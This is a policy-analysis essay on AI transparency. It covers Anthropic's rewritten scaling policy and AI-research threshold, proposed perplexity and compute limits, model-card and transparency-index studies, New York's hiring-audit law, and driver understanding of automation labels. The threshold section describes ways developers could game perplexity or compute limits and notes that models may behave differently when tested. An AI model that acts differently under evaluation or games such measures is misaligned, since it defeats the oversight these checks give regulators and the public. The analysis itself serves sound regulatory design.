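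Several of these critics still credit Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule, rather than waiting until a model had crossed the threshold.

The two sides disagree most about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guarded against was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone during such a period would look alarmist and that its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out that pausing alone could be right in other circumstances.

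Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They also liked that the Risk Reports cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

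Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the extra openness. They suggested some easy commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models.

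The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It announced that it had met the goal in October, nearly three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The comparison covered outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters over almost five months. This is useful work, but a company that sets its own targets can choose ones it expects to reach. Anthropic had expressed "moderate confidence" that it would meet this one.

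Critics of the 2026 rewrite seem right about what the old promise was worth. That doesn't mean Anthropic gamed the policy the way a carmaker adjusts a fuel rating, since it changed the rule openly and gave its reasons, including unflattering ones. Either way, a frontier developer will not reliably stop at a threshold it can rewrite.

### Crossing the research threshold

The threshold for AI research has changed more than any other in the policy.

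| Version | What would count |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two thresholds: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One threshold: fitting two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but measured by progress in what AI can do and not by researchers' productivity |
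| 3.4 (July 2026) | A doubled pace caused substantially by AI; faster progress than there would be without AI is not enough if the overall pace is steady or slowing |

"Double" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Under version 3.4, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold, even if the pace did not double.

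The July change made the threshold harder to cross. It took effect a week before 15 July, the date as of which the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models. In that report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

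A single result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the company meant to stay below the threshold. Economists can detect gaming among firms with 49 employees, just under a 50-employee threshold, only because they have thousands of firms to count. The measurement is also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not speak for it, read the same findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. With that much uncertainty, a company can claim to be on either side of the threshold without misreporting anything.

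On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. An expectation gives earlier warning than a measurement, because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how fast it expected them to improve.

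Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the same amendment, Anthropic removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so securities law may have done as much as the safety policy to make the decision public.

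Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed once doing so no longer implied a pause. His critics can answer that the declaration was easy to make because it had lost most of its consequences. Both are probably right. The remaining consequences are a list of planned measures, such as keeping and analysing complete records of the company's AI development, and a duty to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions.

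That duty is worth having only if the reviewers can publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. METR had better terms for its study of research speed, including the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

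Gaming can also make a company more cautious than its written thresholds require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold when it technically isn't. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

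### Choosing what to measure

A threshold shared by the whole industry would at least keep each company from moving its own. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

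Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and, before each token, gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that really come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going below it.

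The measure has advantages for this purpose. A developer can calculate it repeatedly during training with little effort, and so would get a warning before the model was finished. It produces a number on a continuous scale, whereas somebody has to judge whether a model can attack "many" critical systems. The result also doesn't depend on the testers' skill at eliciting a model's best performance.

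Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Gaming a perplexity threshold could be easy. Suppose a model always ranks the correct token first, with a probability of one half. The developer adds a step that lowers this probability to one quarter and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. Perplexity rises from 2 to 4, so the model looks much weaker, but the correct token still ranks first, and a user who always receives the top-ranked token sees exactly the same text.

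The second trick changes only the unit of measurement, the token. If a model reads a word as two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If it reads the word as a single token, the equivalent prediction has a probability of one quarter and a perplexity of 4. A regulator could prevent this by scoring predictions per character instead of per token, and could catch the first trick by inspecting the model. The regulator would also have to choose the test passages, because a developer could otherwise pick ones that its model predicts poorly.

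Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. A model trained by trial and error can become much better at writing software or breaking into computers without getting better at predicting ordinary text. If regulators based the limit on perplexity, developers would have a reason to stop the first stage of training early and put more effort into the later ones. Like the Japanese carmakers, they would be changing the design to suit the measure, and the models could still become more dangerous.

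Training compute has a similar weakness. It doesn't include the computing power that a finished model uses to work through a problem, and it doesn't account for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The new model would be far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, even if the developer had made no attempt to game it.

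A developer that wanted to game the threshold could train three specialized models with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each and sell them as one agent that passes every task to the right specialist. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but each model would be below the threshold. The European Commission could still designate one of them as posing systemic risk if it learned what the models could do together.

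Testing capabilities directly avoids these problems, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers can also train on the answers to a public test or, if they want a low score, avoid training on anything like it. OpenAI addressed the problem of training on the answers by building a new test for Astra from recently discovered flaws. A regulator could go further by writing its tests after a model is finished and keeping them secret until it has the results.

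It could also apply the duties to any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a score on such a test. The developer of the three specialists would then have to hide what they can do as well as divide the computation. The rule would cover a larger number of harmless models, so it needs a quick way for their developers to show that the duties shouldn't apply.

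## Whether developers answer the questions

Developers can leave awkward questions on a questionnaire blank, answer them vaguely, or publish the answers too late to be useful. Researchers have measured how often this happens with voluntary forms, and New York City's law on hiring tools is a case where some of the answers became compulsory.

### Empty sections on Hugging Face

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined the 74,970 models that were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which of the usual sections were filled in.

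| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. The most popular models had fuller model cards, but most of those still had no Limitations section. The share of cards with a Training section was rising, while the shares with Limitations and Evaluation sections were falling.

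A filled-in section may still contain little information. Of the Limitations sections, 30% discussed weaknesses in the data and 27% weaknesses in the model. Such sections appear in at most a tenth of all cards, although the researchers used software to sort the text, which could have missed some. The Evaluation sections tended to give a single result for a whole test set, without the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

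The Environmental Impact section was an exception. Many developers published one, but few wrote it themselves. About 85% of these sections came from tools that train a model and automatically write part of its card, including an estimate of carbon emissions.

A smaller, more recent study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how to explain the model's outputs. The two studies used different samples and categories, so they can't show whether cards have improved since 2022.

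### Whether a fuller card attracts users

Developers would have a commercial reason to write better cards if users preferred models that had them. Liang and colleagues tested this with 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each to write. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

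The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group should have accounted for any general drop in traffic. With so few models, much of the 29% may be due to chance. The experiment also compared a detailed card with almost none, so it didn't test whether a developer gains or loses users by admitting a serious weakness.

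### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face includes many hobbyists' projects, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, covers large companies. Each edition has 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies for its flagship model. Two researchers score every indicator independently, and the company can then contest the results or publish more information.

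The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), reports a sharp fall in the average score, but the method also changed greatly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the answers | The researchers, from public documents | The companies, in reports written for the Index | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
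| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from asking companies directly. In their reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to provide, such as a statement that the company had not paid people to create training data.

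The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers made some indicators stricter because the old ones had rewarded useless answers. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities with a phrase as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also included xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and each scored only 14.

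Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new indicators. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its fall, although Anthropic also stopped submitting a report and lost only 5 points. The 17-point drop in the average therefore doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. Particular answers that companies stopped giving are better evidence of secrecy. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

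The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, out of 23 that the researchers contacted. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

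Large companies' answers resemble those on Hugging Face only in leaving gaps about testing. The companies publish many test results, but outsiders often can't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Unlike the hobbyists, large companies say least about how they built their models. They earned 27% of the available points for disclosing their data, computing power and other resources, and about half for disclosing how people use the models after release.

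Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, are in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking will improve the worst answers more than the typical ones.

### What agent developers publish about safety

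Agents can do damage directly, so their developers have more to explain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, filled in from what was public at the end of 2025. "None found" means that the researchers found no information, and "None" means they confirmed that something didn't exist.

The index has no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. It is missing 135 of the 240 fields about safety, testing and social impact, or 56%, compared with about 8% of the rest. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the index has no information about testing by outsiders. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

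Disclosure varied widely around the average. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in only one. Companies that build agents on another developer's model often relied on that model's documentation. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This is a serious gap because a model that is safe in a chat window may behave differently when it can browse the web and log in to accounts.

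Some answers were too vague to use. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, disclosed that an outside firm had tested its product's security. It did not publish the method or results, so customers cannot tell whether the product passed.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information and some correspondence, so a large customer might have received better answers under a confidentiality agreement. They also gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments, so most developers passed up an easy opportunity to supply missing information.

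### System cards that came late or not at all

A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model and outsiders can still object. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month. Before then, one of its safety advisers said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results.

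Google called its model "experimental", and OpenAI said its model was "not a frontier model". Each company had put its own model in a category that didn't require a document. Google's explanation is weaker, since the public could already use the model. California's frontier law has since required a report with each new frontier model, and it defines these models by computing power, which makes OpenAI's explanation harder to defend.

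Cards published on time are still hard to compare, partly because companies use the term differently. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by tairc, contrasts OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which described several models and the software that chose between them, with Anthropic's cards, which accompany particular model releases. It also cites a finding by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that these documents vary so much in breadth and depth that readers struggle to tell what a developer doesn't know from what it has left out.

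Companies also choose which results to include, so a card that is accurate and hundreds of pages long can still omit a test on which a rival did better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, such as those for fairness and privacy. In the agent index, developers had published capability scores for nine of the 30 agents, but often no safety results for the same product.

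### New York's law on hiring tools

All the documents discussed so far were voluntary when the researchers studied them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires disclosure, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have the tool independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and notify applicants.

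The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't forbid low ones.

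For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023, as a determined job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

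The hiring agent described earlier would be covered, since it rejects applicants on its score alone. But an employer could have a recruiter glance at each rejection, declare that the score counts for no more than experience or qualifications, and argue that the law no longer applies. Nobody outside the company could check how much the score really counted.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not the kind the law covered. The disclosure rule failed over whom it applied to, before the quality of anyone's answers mattered.

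Employers also had a good reason to stay outside it. An audit that shows a low ratio can help an applicant sue, and federal regulators can use it too. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

### What the published audits left out

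For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations, and estimate that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible because a single audit report may contain dozens of ratios.

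Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results. If *s* of *n* known applicants from a group were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the following example, the most selected group has a rate of 50%.

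| Assumption | Selected | Applicants | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the 50 unknown applicants | 45 | 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All 50 belong to the group, and the tool rejected them | 45 | 150 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All 50 belong to the group, and the tool selected them | 95 | 150 | 63% | 1.27 |

By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

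Other answers were missing or of little use. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but 86% of audits omitted this date. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers, so its published audit might contain almost nothing about its own applicants. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one of these, the scores came from a random number generator. The law doesn't cover age, so an audit of the hiring agent would not show that it rejects people over 55 more often.

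A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that similarly concluded that a tool can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race in particular kinds of job.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized how the city handled complaints and checked employers' compliance.

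New York City reviewed 32 companies and found almost no problems. State auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells the bias audits the law requires.) A technology vendor's post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city found one problem and had received only two complaints in two years.

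The low number of complaints is unsurprising because the city depended on applicants to report violations, and an applicant who never receives a notice doesn't know that a tool was involved. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), reported that the city also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

Enforcement may now be improving. The city promised changes after the audit, and in November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That warning is about the department's work in general, and tougher enforcement alone would still leave employers to decide whether the law covers them.

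### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Answers are easier and faster to compare when they share a fixed format. Gerchick and colleagues had to extract figures from web pages, slides and PDF files, and they recommend a standard machine-readable form, kept in one public place, with old versions preserved. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, went through more than 150 documents to compare what 13 model providers disclose about their models' effects.

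AI may reduce the work of finding this information. For the six companies that did not submit reports to the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search alongside the human team. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. People still had to check its findings, and even a better search would find only what companies had published.

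Giving developers a format doesn't ensure that they answer. Hugging Face had guidelines for its cards, and most authors still skipped the Limitations section. A precise definition doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Under New York's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. The carbon estimates on Hugging Face suggest a better approach, in which software calculates the figure and inserts it in the form. This works for quantities such as energy use or rejection rates, but not for a description of possible misuse.

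There is less evidence that penalties work. New York's fines run up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city catches one violation in 17, an employer that posts nothing can expect to pay about $32,000 a year at most, which may well be less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit based on its own audit. A higher chance of being caught would help more than a higher fine. Penalties for false statements, which California's frontier law includes, make lying riskier. But a developer can respond by answering vaguely or leaving the answer out, so the law also has to penalize missing answers.

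The best evidence for outside review comes from the Comptroller, whose staff found 17 potential violations where the city had found hardly any. They had no stake in the companies or in the city's record. Reviewers paid by the company are less reassuring. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. Outside review of frontier developers is also less reassuring when the company can decide what the reviewer may publish, as Anthropic could with METR's reviews of its Risk Report.

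Giving regulators access to unpublished information is probably the most important remedy, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave New York's department no power to investigate on its own initiative. An official who could see an employer's software contracts and hiring records would know within a day whether the employer used a scoring tool and how much the score counted. Access also deals with the reasonable objection that some answers, such as how a company protects a model from theft, are too sensitive to publish. The public version can then state what the developer withheld and why, and the regulator can check that the full answer exists.

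### What a blank can reveal

Defenders of questionnaires can accept all these findings and still argue that a partial answer is better than a label, because readers can see what is missing. For example, Staufer and colleagues place Perplexity's Comet, an agent that works inside a web browser, at level 4 to 5 for autonomy, which indicates that it acts with little supervision. The blanks in its entry show that they could find no safety tests of the agent itself and no testing by outsiders. A company deciding whether to let Comet use its accounts would want to know this.

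The law behind New York's audits required employers to report how many applicants the calculation had left out. Gerchick and colleagues used those numbers to show that many of the ratios might really be below 0.8. If the law had required only a "pass" or "fail", nobody outside the company could have discovered the problem.

This defence works only if the reader knows who was supposed to answer. An empty field in the agent index is informative because the researchers had already decided to include that agent. In New York, 373 of the 391 employers had posted no audit, but an applicant could learn almost nothing from that without knowing which of them were supposed to post one. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short signed statement each year saying whether any software scores or ranks its applicants. An employer with no such software could do this in a few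 minutes. An employer that uses it would have to disclose the tool or make a false statement that an inspector could check against its contracts.

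## What lay readers understand

A published answer, or a question left blank, helps ordinary readers only if they notice it, understand it and act on it. Doing one of these is weak evidence that they will do the next. The UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions* measured all three for household appliances. Shoppers said they knew where to find the label, and they understood its A-to-G scale better than its figures in kilowatt-hours. But almost everyone interviewed said they didn't focus on the label when deciding what to buy.

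Few researchers have tested AI labels on the public, so most of the evidence comes from cars, food and appliances.

### What drivers know about their own cars

*Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports a survey of 1,212 owners of recent cars, conducted for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. Every car had several features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Most owners liked and trusted the features, but many, and for some features most, misunderstood or didn't know what the technology could do. Only about one in ten had looked for information online, and hardly any had tried a government website, so a regulator that posts developers' answers on its site shouldn't expect many drivers to read them.

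People are also poor judges of their own understanding. For *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers recruited online. Buyers of new cars rated their knowledge of two features higher than buyers of used cars did, but the two groups did equally well on the researchers' tests. Asking people whether a label is clear may therefore measure their confidence more than their comprehension.

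### Telling the levels apart

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested the SAE levels directly in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, a 2018 online survey of 292 drivers. Of these, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions, and the other 181 saw simpler ones the researchers wrote. For each kind of automation, people ticked which of four tasks they would do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They got a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank.

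The average score was 2.77 out of 4, compared with an average of 2 from flipping a coin for each task. People did best on the lowest and highest levels and worse on the middle ones, where mistakes about who is watching the road are most dangerous. They had the definitions in front of them, so drivers who see only a level number would probably do worse.

Plainer wording had mixed results. The simpler terms scored higher than SAE's for two of the six kinds of automation, lower for two and about the same for the rest. One of the two improvements isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers replaced Level 3 with something different, a "self-driving test vehicle" supervised by a professional. Their replacement for Level 4, a car that drives itself only in certain conditions, averaged 1.62, which is worse than random guessing would score. Some people may have reasonably assumed that they would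 still have to drive in other conditions. Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding", but they didn't test this.

The best-known survey figures on this subject are less reliable. The market research company J.D. Power (2021) gave people seven descriptions and asked which one defined a "fully automated self-driving vehicle". It counted two as correct, and 37% of people chose one of those, compared with the 29% expected from random guessing.

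Philip Koopman, who proposed the driving modes described earlier, called this a nonsense question in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. The question used a term that SAE advises against and accepted a description of Level 4 as the definition of "fully automated", which is wrong under SAE's standard. Koopman's larger point was that if a team of survey, technology and education specialists could misread the standard, ordinary drivers have little chance of understanding it.

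JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of owners could identify full automation in April 2026, up from 43% in 2024. If the company still scores the question the same way, Koopman's criticism applies to these figures too, although the rise suggests that people are learning something. The company's index of comfort with self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100 over the same period. This doesn't necessarily mean that education has failed, since people who understand the technology better may have good reasons to avoid using it.

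### The effect of a name

Drivers usually learn a product's name before its level of automation. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, chosen at random, without being told which company used them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

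All five products were Level 2, so the difference of at least 15 percentage points came from the name alone. California didn't have to prove that Tesla's names had confused anyone in order to win its advertising case, but this survey is fairly good evidence that "Autopilot" confused people.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment that also measured what 90 drivers did on the road. Half of them learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized its abilities. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise, and both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information.

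*What's in a name?* (Morris, 2020), an article in Fortune, reports that 42% of the AutonoDrive group (about 19 of 45 people) overestimated the system after the training, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group (about 5 people). Some believed that the car would react to a construction worker standing in the road, although the materials explicitly said it would not. On a motorway drive of about 31 miles, the AutonoDrive group spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel and were more likely to take more than five seconds to respond when the system switched itself off. Many of the differences in belief lasted through the drive, and some grew.

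The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it suggests that a complete and truthful disclosure isn't enough, because the AutonoDrive group received one.

A better name doesn't solve the problem either. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. The share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though its name had caused much less confusion than Autopilot's in the telephone survey. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The journal version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of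 regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), covers about 200 users of each system. These people had chosen their own cars, so differences between the drivers may explain some of the gap.

A short reminder of the driver's job seems to help people understand it. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 people videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw names in the style of car marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The other saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and for most systems a line about the driver's role, such as "Please supervise and correct". The second group answered 73% of the questions about the driver's role correctly, compared with 50% for the first. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about which activities were allowed,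 such as taking a nap. The sample was small, and everyone in it worked for Germany's federal highway institute, though not in its automotive engineering division.

Drivers don't use anything like a single scale when they describe automation in their own words. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 Californians after a drive in a car that appeared to have both a Level 2 and a Level 4 mode but was driven by a person hidden in the back seat. About half of what the participants said concerned their own role, such as how much attention they had to pay. The rest concerned traffic, types of road and what the car could do. These are close to the subjects that supporters of structured questions want developers to cover.

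### Letters and numbers on food

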